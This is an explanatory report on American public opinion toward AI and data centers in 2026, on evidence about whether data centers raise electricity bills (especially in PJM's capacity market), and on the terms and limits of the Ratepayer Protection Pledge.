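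In an earlier Economist/YouGov poll, conducted May 9–11 with an opt-in panel, a higher share, 71%, said AI was moving too fast (YouGov, 2026). The four pollsters worded the question differently, so the gaps between their results aren't evidence of a trend. Together, the polls suggest that roughly 60% to 70% of Americans held this view from January to September.

More Americans want AI companies to slow down than to stop. In September, Quinnipiac offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Forty-seven percent of respondents wanted them to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Large majorities also want more rules. Eighty-six percent told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 68% told Annenberg that the government had done too little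 to regulate AI. Putting data centers on old industrial sites or giving their neighbors cheaper electricity would do little to address objections to the speed of the technology.

### Whether people would accept a data center nearby

The best-known result comes from Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026), published on May 13. The survey ran from March 2 to 18, before the hearing. Gallup asked people whether they would favor or oppose "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". Forty-eight percent were strongly opposed and 23% somewhat opposed, while 20% were somewhat in favor and 7% strongly in favor. Gallup asks a similar question about nuclear power plants, and 53% opposed having one in their area. The highest opposition to a local nuclear plant since 2001 was 63%.

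Gallup had never asked about data centers before, and comparing its poll with other pollsters' results can create a false trend. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reported an early 2026 POLITICO poll in which 28% opposed a data center in their area and 37% favored one. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reported that Annenberg found 49% opposed in February and March, and Quinnipiac 65% in March. Different answer options probably explain much of the gap between these polls, which would otherwise suggest that opposition more than doubled within weeks. Annenberg lets people say they neither support nor oppose a data center, which a quarter did in the summer, while Gallup's four options all require a choice.

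Annenberg asked the same question before and after the hearing, so it gives the clearest comparison. Opposition to new data centers "in their area" rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Support fell from 21% to 14%, so the new opponents seem to have included both former supporters and people who previously had no view. The 12-point rise in opposition is well beyond the margin of error, which is about 5 points for a change between two samples of this size.

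Pew surveyed much larger samples, with 8,512 adults on January 20–26 and 10,548 from July 20 to August 9. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy 2026) reported that the share calling data centers mostly bad for the quality of life of people nearby rose from 30% to 49%. The share calling them mostly bad for home energy costs rose from 38% to 50%, and for the environment from 39% to 54%. Opinion also worsened on the benefits that the industry advertises. The share calling data centers mostly bad for local jobs rose from 15% to 24%, and for local tax revenue from 12% to 21%.

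The table compares repeated questions about data centers with repeated questions about AI. The earlier polls were all taken before the hearing and the later ones all after it.

| Source | Negative answer | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Oppose new data centers in their area | 49% (Feb.–Mar. 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |
| Kennedy | Data centers mostly bad for quality of life nearby | 30% (Jan. 2026) | 49% (July–Aug. 2026) |
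| Boudreau | Oppose a data center in their local community | 32% (Dec. 2025) | 58% (Sept. 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the country will be negative | 42% (Feb.–Mar. 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (Mar. 2026) | 53% (Sept. 2026) |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI | 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
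| Boudreau | Unfavorable view of AI | 41% (Dec. 2025) | 51% (Sept. 2026) |

Most of the measured shift in voters' opinion against data centers came before Wright's warning. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) reports that in March 2025, 65% of voters favored building them across the United States and 14% were opposed. By December, 45% were in favor and 42% opposed, and in April 2026 about 36% were in favor and 53% opposed.

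Late summer polls found that local opposition to data centers was still high and perhaps growing. Embold Research surveyed 2,045 registered voters by text message on August 8–13 for Heatmap Pro, which sells data on local opposition to energy projects and data centers. Three-quarters said they would oppose a data center near their home, and more than six in ten would strongly oppose one, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). TechRadar (2026) reported that only 4% would strongly support one, down from 13% a year earlier.

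Opinion shifted much less in the Economist/YouGov polls, and the changes were small enough that they could be due to chance. In a poll that Pluribus News cited, 60% opposed a new data center in their community, 48% called data center construction bad for the country and 23% called it good. In the August 28–31 poll, nearly two-thirds were opposed, 51% called construction bad for the country and 20% called it good (YouGov, *Nearly two-thirds of Americans oppose data center construction in their community*, 2026).

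By the fall, the "not in my backyard" attitude that Gallup described no longer fully explained opposition to data centers, because many people also objected to them nationally. In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, about two-thirds opposed new data centers anywhere in the country, and even more opposed them in their own community. In Navigator's polls, the share calling data centers bad for the country rose from 18% in December to 41% in September.

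### Party, age and place

Democrats are more hostile than Republicans to both AI and data centers, though Republicans also tend to oppose data centers near them. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 53% of independents opposed new data centers in their area. Gallup found a wider gap between the parties, with 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans strongly opposed. Half of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement told Navigator that they viewed data centers unfavorably. Data Center Watch had also found opposition among local politicians of both parties.

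The parties are further apart on AI itself. In the October poll, 63% of Democrats called it bad for society, while Republicans were slightly more likely to call it good (51%) than bad (47%). The gap between the parties on whether AI is advancing too quickly may have widened during 2026. YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought it was on May 29–June 1, and AP-NORC found 76% and 54% in September, though different wording and panels may explain part of the change. Neither party has gained much trust from the public's unease. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

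Poll results by age are less reliable because they rest on small groups. Annenberg found the most opposition to local data centers among adults under 30, at 70%, and less among people 65 and older, at 57%. Navigator found people 55 and older among the most opposed, at 63%, and Gallup found no meaningful difference by age. If a fifth of Annenberg's sample was under 30, that group had about 260 people and a margin of error of at least 6 points. The three polls could easily have produced these results even if the generations differ little.

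Wright's remark that opposition was growing "particularly across rural America" also calls for caution. When Gallup asked about a local data center in March, it found no meaningful difference in opposition between urban, suburban and rural residents. Opposition varied more by region, at 76% in the Midwest, 75% in the South, 68% in the East and 63% in the West.

In September, Navigator found that 55% of rural Americans viewed AI unfavorably, compared with 51% of suburban and 45% of urban residents. It also found that 62% of rural residents viewed data centers unfavorably, compared with 58% of the country. The four-point differences mean little in groups this small, but the ten-point gap between rural and urban views of AI may be real. Party affiliation would not explain that gap, since rural areas lean Republican and Trump's voters viewed AI more favorably than Kamala Harris's did.

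The polls suggest that opposition is at least as common in rural places as elsewhere. They don't show whether it is growing there, because Gallup has asked its question only once and Navigator's report gives rural figures for September alone. Like the record of local disputes, they cannot show that opposition is rising faster there than elsewhere.

### Distance, use and priorities

Milltown Partners, an advisory firm, found that only 8% of Americans who oppose data centers live near one (Fortune, 2026), so most opponents are judging by what they have heard or what they expect. This doesn't show that people who live near data centers mind them less, because the share of all Americans who live near one may be just as small.

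CBS News' *More oppose than favor data centers in their area* (2026) reported that few people claimed to know a lot about data centers. Pew Research Center's *Views of data centers’ impact are more negative* (2026) reported that in a January survey, 67% of people who had heard a lot about data centers called them mostly bad for home energy costs, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little. People who already dislike data centers may pay more attention to news about them, but the result still casts some doubt on Wright's hope that better communication would win people over.

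Distrust has also not stopped people from using AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of adults using it every day for personal activities rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% that November, while the share who never did so fell from 51% to 38%. Quinnipiac's "more harm" share rose over roughly the same period. In September 2026, 55% of Americans told Navigator they used AI tools at least once a week.

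Heavy users of AI think better of it than nonusers do. In Annenberg's summer survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But the two groups opposed local data centers at similar rates, 60% of heavy users and 64% of nonusers. Wider use may improve AI's reputation without making data centers easier to build.

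Answering a poll also takes little effort, and AI is a priority for few people. In September Navigator asked Americans what the president and Congress should focus on, and 16% named AI, up from 7% in December. Sixty percent named inflation and the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 38% health care. This is a good reason to doubt that most of the 58% who told Navigator they opposed a local data center would attend a zoning hearing about it. But the gap between AI and the cost of living is partly artificial, because people who name the cost of living may be thinking of their electric bills. Navigator also found that the most common worry about data centers, named by 44%, was that they would use too much energy and raise utility costs.

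### Fear of data centers and fear of AI

Some pollsters think people object to data centers because they are anxious about AI. The consultancy Public First surveyed 2,007 adults online on August 8–12 for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF (2026) reported that a majority supported building data centers when the question said they would serve online banking or video streaming. Seb Wride, Public First's head of research, said the opposition was "reflecting growing concern about AI in general". If that is right, developers face opposition that stems from a national debate about AI, which they cannot settle at a county hearing.

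Change Research found much weaker evidence for this in April, when it tested two versions of a question about building data centers nationally. One version mentioned that data centers power technologies such as AI, and the other described them only as facilities that store information and process data. When AI was mentioned, 35% supported building them and 55% were opposed. When it wasn't, 37% supported building them and 51% were opposed.

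The results of these two experiments can be reconciled. By 2026 many people probably thought of AI when they heard "data center", so leaving out "AI" changed little. Naming online banking replaced AI with a service that most people already use and want. This suggests that a data center's purpose affects how people see it, but does not show that AI is the main reason for the opposition.

Opponents mostly gave other reasons. In April, Gallup asked them to explain their view in their own words, and half mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining answers were concerns about AI.

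The timing also counts against Wride's explanation. In Annenberg's surveys, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points while views of AI stayed flat, so a worsening opinion of AI can hardly have caused the increase. Public First's own slides, *The opposition to data centers* (2026), report that support fell dramatically between January and July and that more Americans had come to see data centers as "resource drains". Anxiety about AI probably adds to the opposition and makes it harder to resolve through bargaining, but the growth in 2026 seems to have come more from what people believed data centers would do to their water, surroundings and bills.

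In the POLITICO poll from early 2026, supporters of a local data center still outnumbered opponents. But higher energy bills alone could reduce support, which fell from 37% to 23% if the center would add $5 a month to people's bills, and to 12% if it would add $50.

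## Do data centers raise electricity bills?

Data centers have raised other customers' bills since June 2025 in PJM, the grid that serves all or parts of 13 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states and Washington, DC. Before then, they probably had not raised bills in the country as a whole, and one study finds that they slightly lowered household rates. Their effect depends mostly on whether a region has spare power and, if it doesn't, on who pays for new plants and lines.

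### How one customer affects another's rate

A regulated utility adds up the money it needs for a year, including fuel, wages, the gradual recovery of what it spent on plants and lines, and a profit on that investment. A state commission reviews the total and divides it among households, businesses and factories, mainly by how much electricity each group uses overall and in the busiest hours. The commission approves rates meant to collect each group's share. Much of the total is fixed, since the utility has to recover the cost of a power line whether it is busy or idle, so a household's rate depends partly on how much electricity everyone else buys.

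A hypothetical utility has $1 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), so it charges 10 cents per kWh, excluding fuel. Then a data center opens that uses 2 billion kWh a year, about as much as 230 megawatts of equipment running nonstop.

| New fixed costs per year | Who pays them | Costs shared ÷ kWh | Other customers' rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No one | $1.0 billion ÷ 12 billion | 8.3 cents |
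| $200 million | All customers | $1.2 billion ÷ 12 billion | 10 cents |
| $400 million | All customers | $1.4 billion ÷ 12 billion | 11.7 cents |
| $400 million | The data center alone | $1.0 billion ÷ 10 billion | 10 cents |

At $200 million, each new kWh costs 10 cents, the same as the old average, so the rate stays level. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit funded largely by utilities, says in a white paper summarized by the American Public Power Association that new demand lowers average rates when serving it costs less than the current average. This is most likely in regions that have spare capacity or can build new plants cheaply.

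If the data center pays the whole $400 million itself, the rate for other customers stays the same. To lower their rate, it would also have to pay part of the old $1 billion. If it contributed another $100 million, the others would pay 9 cents. A promise that data centers will "pay their own way" is therefore only a promise not to raise other customers' bills. Even that is hard to check, because a new transmission line usually serves many customers and the commission has to decide how much of it the data center made necessary.

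In a wholesale electricity market, the most expensive plant needed in a given hour generally sets the price of all the power sold in that hour. A data center that adds to demand can bring a costlier plant into use, raising the bill for everyone who buys at the market price. The effect can fade as new, more efficient plants open. Data centers can also raise the price of natural gas by increasing the amount that power plants burn.

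### One price for everyone in a capacity market

PJM also pays power plants in advance to be available, through a capacity market. It normally forecasts peak demand about three years before each delivery year, which runs from June to May, and adds a reserve. Plant owners offer their capacity at a price, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. Every accepted plant receives the price of the most expensive offer accepted. Utilities and other companies that supply customers pay that price for each megawatt, no matter whose demand grew.

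This can make a modest amount of new demand very expensive for everyone else. Suppose a region buys 100,000 megawatts of capacity at $50 per megawatt per day, or $5 million a day. Data centers then add 5,000 megawatts of demand, and the owners of the last plants needed to serve them ask for $150, which becomes the price for all capacity. The data centers pay $750,000 a day for their own capacity, but the cost to other customers triples to $15 million a day, even though they need no more than before.

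The real increase in PJM was larger. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) gives the clearing price in each auction. The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, shows how much data center demand PJM's forecasts included.

| Delivery year | Clearing price per megawatt-day | Data center demand in the forecast |
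|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | not given |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 7,927 megawatts |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | 11,993 megawatts |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | 17,071 megawatts |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 21,470 megawatts |

The price leveled off after 2026 because of temporary caps, not because supply caught up. Without the cap, suppliers would have paid about $3.2 billion more for 2026/27, according to Monitoring Analytics (2026) in its annual report on 2025. In the auction for 2027/28, PJM fell 6,517 megawatts short of what it needed for reliability. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortfall to an "unprecedented surge in data center load" and global supply-chain problems.

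High prices have so far attracted few new plants, although they are supposed to encourage construction. Only about 525 megawatts of new or upgraded capacity cleared in the July 2026 auction for 2028/29, Power Magazine reported. New Jersey's investigation attributes this to uncertainty about how much data center demand will arrive and about PJM's plans to change the market. The caps may also contribute. *Understanding The Fraught Politics Of Powering AI* (Worland, 2026) reports critics' warnings that the caps could discourage investment. If so, they would hold down bills now but tighten supply later.

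### How much data centers have cost PJM's customers

The monitor isolates the effect of data centers by calculating what each auction would have cost without their demand. It attributes $6.3 billion (38.2%) of the $16.4 billion in capacity charges for 2028/29 to data centers, and $29.4 billion (46.2%) of the charges over the last four auctions.

These sums overstate how much data centers have added to household bills, though critics often cite them that way. The totals include what data centers pay for their own capacity, and businesses share the rest with households. The $16.4 billion is also the clearing price multiplied by all the capacity accepted, but utilities don't pay the auction price for supply from their own plants or private contracts, as Power Magazine noted. About $12.8 billion of the $29.4 billion hasn't reached anyone's bill yet because it is for the two delivery years that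 begin in June 2027 and June 2028.

Of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to data centers in the auction for 2027/28, about $6.2 billion was for data centers that did not exist yet but might come online by then, Utility Dive reported. If developers cancel them, customers will have paid for capacity that nobody needed. Forecasts are uncertain partly because developers may propose the same project in several places, and PJM's staff suggested that utilities check for duplicates. Local opposition adds to the uncertainty because it is hard to predict which projects it will stop.

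The wholesale cost of power in PJM is a better measure of the present effect. The average cost, including energy, capacity and transmission, rose from $76.16 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2025 to $114.50 in the first half of 2026. According to Monitoring Analytics, $11.11 of the 2026 cost, or 9.7%, came from data centers' effect on capacity prices. A later report put it at $10.48, or 9%, according to Utility Dive (2026). Either figure is about one cent per kWh, so a household using 900 kWh a month would pay roughly $9 more if suppliers passed the cost on evenly.

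Energy accounted for about 61% of the year's increase in wholesale costs, more than capacity did. Much of that rise came in the winter, with energy averaging $155 per megawatt-hour in January and $40 in March. Data centers run year-round, so they can worsen a winter shortage but can't alone explain such a large drop in two months. The monitor's estimate also omits any effect data centers had on energy and transmission prices. Its president, Joseph Bowring, told Utility Dive that they have raised those prices too. The estimate of one cent per kWh is therefore probably too low, though the monitor had not estimated these other effects.

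Household bills rise by a smaller percentage than these wholesale figures because capacity is only a fraction of wholesale costs, which are only part of retail bills (PJM, 2026). The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that recent auction increases had added as much as $20 to $30 a month to bills in some parts of PJM. That estimate applies only to the places where the increase was largest, and it includes any increase that would have happened without data centers.

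### National prices in 2025 and 2026

Electricity has become more expensive almost everywhere. The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) puts the average residential price at 16.5 cents per kWh in 2024 and 17.2 cents in 2025, an increase of about 4%. It forecast further increases of about 6% in 2026, to 18.2 cents, and 3% in 2027, to 18.7 cents.

Electricity demand is rising along with prices. The EIA expected national consumption to grow from a record 4,195 billion kWh in 2025 to 4,397 billion in 2027, in large part because of data centers, EnergyNow (2026) reported. But this correlation doesn't prove that demand is raising prices. Natural gas generates about 40% of the country's electricity, and its price at Henry Hub, the main American trading point, was 88.5% higher in November 2025 than a year earlier.

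State figures suggest that PJM's capacity auctions contributed to higher rates. Utility Dive reported from EIA data that average rates for all customers rose 6.8% nationally in the year to November 2025, but 25.9% in Washington, DC, 20.3% in Pennsylvania and 18.6% in Ohio. All three are in PJM, where the first of the high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. Washington has little room for large data centers, but its residents pay a capacity price that reflects demand in Virginia and Ohio.

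The longer-term increase in electricity prices is smaller after adjusting for inflation. According to Utility Dive, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026) found that average rates rose 2.6% after inflation in 2025 and were about 3% higher than in 2019. Before adjusting for inflation, household rates have risen 33% since 2019, compared with 26% for commercial customers and 27% for industrial ones.

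The laboratory, which is part of Wright's own department, has also compared price changes with demand growth in each state. Prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew, which is consistent with fixed costs being spread over more electricity sales. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review of this research by the consultancy E3, notes that the laboratory's more recent work found an exception in the PJM region. The pattern also does not prove that growth held prices down, because companies with large electricity needs may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. Wiser, one of the laboratory's researchers, wrote that the likely effect of data centers "could go either way" in the presentation *Impact of Data Center Load Growth on Retail Electricity Prices* (2025).

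The same problem weakens *Have data centers increased the price of electricity* (2026), by the Institute for Energy Research, an advocacy group. It found no correlation between the number of data centers in a state and its current electricity price, and concluded that the policies of Democratic-led states explain the price differences. Counting data centers gives a small server building the same weight as a one-gigawatt campus. The comparison also misses costs that cross state lines. In PJM, a state with few data centers pays for the capacity that its neighbors' data centers require.

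### Evidence that data centers lowered rates before 2025

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), a working paper written mainly at EPRI, provides the best evidence for a benefit. It covers 48 states from 2015 to 2024. Because developers prefer states with cheap electricity, the paper uses the length of interstate highway planned in each state in 1947 as a stand-in for data centers. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow those highways, and data centers tend to be built near the cables. If the 1947 plan affects today's electricity prices only through data centers, after accounting for population and the size of the economy, then price differences that track the plan show how data centers affected prices.

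By this method, data centers lowered residential prices. The main estimate is an elasticity of −0.035, meaning that a 10% increase in data center capacity lowers prices by about 0.35%. The paper describes this as a 3.5% fall for every doubling of capacity, but its equation is logarithmic, so a doubling implies a 2.4% fall. The paper also says that data center growth in 2019–2024 cut the average customer's rate by 6%, but that figure uses the estimate for the full decade. The estimate for 2019–2024 alone is about half as large, which would make the cut closer to 3%.

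Even these smaller figures are uncertain because they rely on highway length to predict a state's data center capacity. Highway length predicts capacity only weakly over the full decade, though better after 2019, and Watten and colleagues used statistical tests designed for weak predictors. It might also affect power prices in other ways, for instance because large, thinly populated states need more wire per customer. A simpler comparison of each state with itself over time found an effect close to zero. It is safer to conclude that data centers did not noticeably raise residential rates before 2025 than that they lowered them by a particular amount.

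Even if data centers lower a utility's average cost per kWh, households could be paying part of the data centers' share. Watten and colleagues found no sign that this was widespread. When businesses and factories in a state used more electricity, households there tended to pay slightly less. But a Georgia Tech working paper cited by E3 found that retail rates rose slightly, on average, after the first data center opened in some US counties, a result E3 considered preliminary. Both findings could be right, because households across a state can benefit on average even if costs rise at one local utility.

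Watten and colleagues warn that shortages could reverse the effect. Gas turbine manufacturers have a backlog, transformers are scarce, tariffs have made solar panels more expensive, and federal actions have stalled approvals for wind and solar projects. Each of these raises the cost of new supply, making it more likely that serving a data center costs more than the old average. They doubt that data centers had moved the price of gas much by 2024, when the plants that powered them burned about 2% of the country's gas. American gas trades in a world market that dilutes any local increase in demand. But they note that the 2026 blockade of the Strait of Hormuz left US export terminals full, trapping additional gas in the domestic market, where American demand has more influence on the price.

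Virginia shows how much the timing matters. It has more data centers than any other state, yet its residential electricity prices rose at about the average rate from 2015 to 2024. By July 2026 they had risen more than 13% in a year, according to Rogelberg's *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper* (2026).

### What Texas could expect

Texas has no capacity market, so a shortage there affects customers mainly through hourly power prices. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026), published in November, simulates the effect of building all 371 data centers announced in the state, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. With 2023 weather, simulated household costs from May to October rose by 1.64 cents per kWh, or about $15 a month for a household using 900 kWh. About two-thirds of the increase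 came from higher wholesale prices and the rest from charges for new transmission.

The result depends heavily on where developers build power plants. The increase falls to 0.92 cents if they can put new gas plants beside the data centers. It rises to 1.87 cents if data centers pay none of the shared transmission charges. It also varies with the weather, from 1.28 to 2.26 cents across five years of weather data.

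This is a forecast of a building boom that may never fully happen, partly because of the opposition described in earlier sections. But a smaller boom would not reduce the cost proportionally. With a quarter of the announced demand, the wholesale part of the increase was still 0.67 cents, compared with 1.12 cents for all of it.

Location also affects whether the grid can serve a data center at all. Zhou and colleagues simulated adding five gigawatts of demand at six places without building anything new. The grid failed to deliver 34.5 gigawatt-hours over the season in Houston, and more than 500 times as much in Childress, a small town in the rural north. Data centers built in remote counties for the cheap land may need the most expensive power lines.

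The investment bank Goldman Sachs projected that building AI infrastructure would raise electricity costs nationwide by 6% between 2026 and 2027 and by another 3% by 2028. Boak and Daly (2026) reported in *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers* that the consultancy ICF estimated growing demand could raise monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030. ICF's estimate covers rising electricity demand in general, and its wide range shows how uncertain the cost of supplying data centers in 2030 is.

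### Contracts that protect other customers

Building for demand that never arrives is a particular danger. If the invented utility spends $400 million a year on plants and lines for a data center that never opens, its other customers must cover $1.4 billion in costs while buying 10 billion kWh. Their rate rises to 14 cents per kWh, which is higher than in any case in the table. Asa Watten told Rogelberg that this kind of unused capacity could make data centers raise prices in a way they had not before.

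Large-load tariffs, which are separate rates and contract terms for very large customers, exist mainly to prevent this. A typical one requires the data center to sign a long contract and pay a minimum bill even if it uses little power. The data center may also have to pay for its own substation, provide a financial guarantee and pay a fee if it leaves early. If the invented utility's contract guaranteed 80% of the $400 million and the data center never opened, it would still owe $320 million a year, and the other customers' rate would rise to 10.8 cents instead of 14.

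According to Boak and Daly, dozens of state legislatures and utility commissions have moved to make data centers pay for their electricity, including the new plants and lines it requires. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware are among the states that have sought minimum bills or long-term contracts. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, signed a law in May that he said would stop utilities from passing data centers' energy costs on to households and small businesses.

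These rules work best where one utility owns the power plants, the transmission lines and the local wires, because the state commission can see most of the costs and assign them. In PJM, a state tariff can make a data center pay for its substation and its share of transmission, but it can't stop the data center's demand from raising the capacity price for everyone else. Bowring has said that technology companies therefore can't keep the promise in the Ratepayer Protection Pledge under PJM's current rules.

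Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to take data centers out of the regular auction. Data centers would instead contract for their own new power plants or buy capacity under 15-year contracts in a separate auction open only to new plants. The regular auction would then clear at a lower price based on everyone else's demand. Data centers would probably pay more than they do now, and they would risk paying for plants they turned out not to need. Bowring argued that they would benefit too, because they would secure a reliable supply.

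### Wright's claim that data centers bring prices down

Wright had been predicting lower electricity prices for about a year before he credited data centers with producing them. In 2025, when prices were already rising more than 5% a year, he blamed the "momentum of the Obama-Biden policies" but expected voters to blame Republicans, according to E&E News' *Trump Energy secretary*. Late that year he said the increases would stop "very soon" and that prices would fall later in Trump's term, according to Fox Business' *Energy secretary says electricity prices will drop under Trump administration policies*. The Washington Examiner's *Chris Wright tells voters to 'fire me' if electricity prices aren't cut* reported that he said it would be the administration's fault if prices did not fall during Trump's second term.

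He went further on Fox News on July 15, 2026, the day after New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, halted construction of large data centers for a year. He said Hochul had it "exactly backward" because data centers were "the greatest tool we have right now" to stop electricity prices from rising and eventually to lower them. He said New York's expensive power had "nothing to do with data centers" and blamed the state's ban on fracking, its obstruction of a gas pipeline and its climate law, according to Common Dreams' *Contrary to Evidence, Trump Energy Secretary Says Data Centers Are Best Tool*.

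Common Dreams, a progressive news site, noted that Wright did not explain how data centers would do this. The most likely explanation, given in the first row of the table, is that a large new customer helps pay for the existing grid. Trump gave another on July 23, when he promised that "electricity bills for American families will actually come down" because data centers would generate surplus power and send it to the grid.

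Critics pointed to PJM's auction, whose results had come out the day before Wright's interview. PJM had named data centers as the main reason for the growth in demand. More Perfect Union, a media organization focused on labor, said it was "not a matter of debate" that data centers push prices up. The objection also came from the right. *Energy Secretary Wright Says Data Centers Will Bring Power Prices Down* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in the conservative magazine The New American, agreed with Wright about green energy policies but called his claim about data centers "bewildering".

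Both sides generalized from evidence that holds only in some places. The critics are right that data centers have raised bills where supply is short and one price applies to everyone, as in PJM since June 2025. But Wright was discussing New York, which has its own grid operator, so PJM's auction doesn't refute what he said about that state. The strongest evidence for Wright is the national record before 2025, which doesn't fit the critics' claim. His claim is most plausible where a utility has spare capacity, or can add it for less than its current average cost, and where a long contract makes the data center pay more than the cost of serving it.

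His claim that clean-energy policy is to blame is harder to judge. Prices have risen most in the Northeast and on the West Coast, where Democrats have governed most states and pursued such policies. But Watten and colleagues attribute much of California's increase of nearly 40% from 2021 to 2024 to the costs of wildfires, and rates in Ohio, a gas-producing state with a Republican government, rose far faster than the national average. Wright could answer that earlier policies closed coal plants across PJM and left the region short of power. That may be part of the explanation, but the monitor's estimate removes only the data centers' demand, so it measures what they added to costs given the plants PJM had left. Some current policies also push prices up. Rhodium Group, a research firm, lists the early end of federal tax credits among the reasons wind and solar power are becoming more expensive.

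Wright's prediction that the increases would stop "very soon" has already failed, since the EIA expected residential prices to rise faster in 2026 than in 2025. The promised decline by the end of Trump's term is still possible, at least in regions with cheap gas and room to build. The promise will be hardest to keep in PJM, where auctions have already set capacity prices above $300 per megawatt-day through May 2029, four months after Trump leaves office.

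## What companies and the government promised communities

At the April hearing, Wright offered two practical answers to the opposition: the Ratepayer Protection Pledge and building on old industrial land, such as the former uranium plant near Portsmouth, Ohio. Both were under way before Kaptur spoke. The first companies had signed the pledge six weeks earlier, and Wright had attended the Portsmouth groundbreaking on March 20.

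### The terms of the pledge

Trump announced the pledge in his State of the Union address on February 24, 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on March 4, according to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026). In the proclamation Trump issued that day, printed in the Federal Register (2026), the companies "guarantee" that data centers' energy needs won't increase household electricity costs. The White House's *Data centers pay their way. Ratepayers pay theirs* lists five commitments about what each company will do, but a company could keep all five and data centers could still raise household electricity costs.

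The most important commitment is to "build, bring, or buy" enough generation for a company's new demand and to pay the full cost. The power has to come from plants that are new or "otherwise additive", so a company can't buy the output of an existing plant and leave other customers to compete for the rest. It promises extra supply for the public only "where possible". The text sets no deadline for the new plants to start running. If a data center opens two years before its power plant, it draws on existing supply in the meantime, which can raise the price for everyone in a region as short of capacity as PJM.

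Companies also promise to pay for all the new lines, substations and other delivery upgrades that their data centers require, including those elsewhere in the network. They don't promise to help pay for the existing grid, although a large customer can lower other people's rates by doing so.

Signers agree to negotiate separate rate terms with utilities and state governments, and to pay for the power and equipment built for them whether or not they use the electricity. Like large-load tariffs, this commitment addresses the risk that a data center never opens and leaves others to pay its costs. But the pledge doesn't specify a contract length, minimum payment or financial guarantee, so a company could comply with either a five-year or a 20-year contract.

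The promises to communities are less specific. Companies promised to hire locally and set up training programs, but did not commit to a number of jobs or a sum of money. They also promised to coordinate with grid operators and, "wherever possible", make their backup generators available during shortages. None of the five commitments covers water, noise, farmland or the secrecy about who is behind a project, all issues that angered people in Louisa County.

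### Whether the pledge "forces" anyone to pay

According to a memo on the April 15 hearing by Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid, Wright said the pledge "forces" developers to bring money to communities upfront and to sign agreements that stop power prices from rising. The memo paraphrases him, so the verb may not be his. Either way, it is wrong, because the pledge has companies "voluntarily negotiate" their rates and includes no promise of upfront payment to communities. The White House's *RATEPAYER PROTECTION PLEDGE PROCLAMATION* (2026) has two operative clauses, one declaring that the pledge carries out national policy and the other recording that seven companies accepted it.

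The official pledge page lists no penalty for breaking the promises and names nobody to check on them. Worland described the pledge as voluntary, "with no enforcement mechanism". A company that broke it would risk its reputation and its standing with the White House, but would face legal consequences only under a contract or a state rule. This allows a more generous reading of Wright's point, since a company's contract with its utility can force it to pay. But the pledge only commits the company to negotiate such a contract.

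Critics objected to the pledge from the start. Trevor Higgins of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, called it "a vague and largely meaningless effort" that guaranteed ratepayers no protection, FedScoop reported. Energy market experts also doubted that making data centers supply their own electricity would protect households, according to *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge* (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026).

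On its pledge page, the administration acknowledges that skeptics, including The Wall Street Journal, questioned whether anyone could enforce the pledge when state regulators and the buyers and sellers of electricity determine the price of power. It responds that all of these parties have now made commitments too. This reasonably answers the complaint that technology companies can't set rates by themselves, but the administration does not say there what happens when a signer fails to pay.

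### The expansion in July

Trump brought in the new signers on July 23 at a ceremony at EPA headquarters. The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) announced more than 200 additional signers. Boak and Daly reported that 23 governors and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 developers, had signed by that day. By November the White House claimed that more than 300 organizations had signed, many of them small rural electric cooperatives.

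The White House also says the pledge covers 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses and protects 263 million people. These figures reflect how many customers the signers serve, not how many have a rate or contract that shields them from data center costs.

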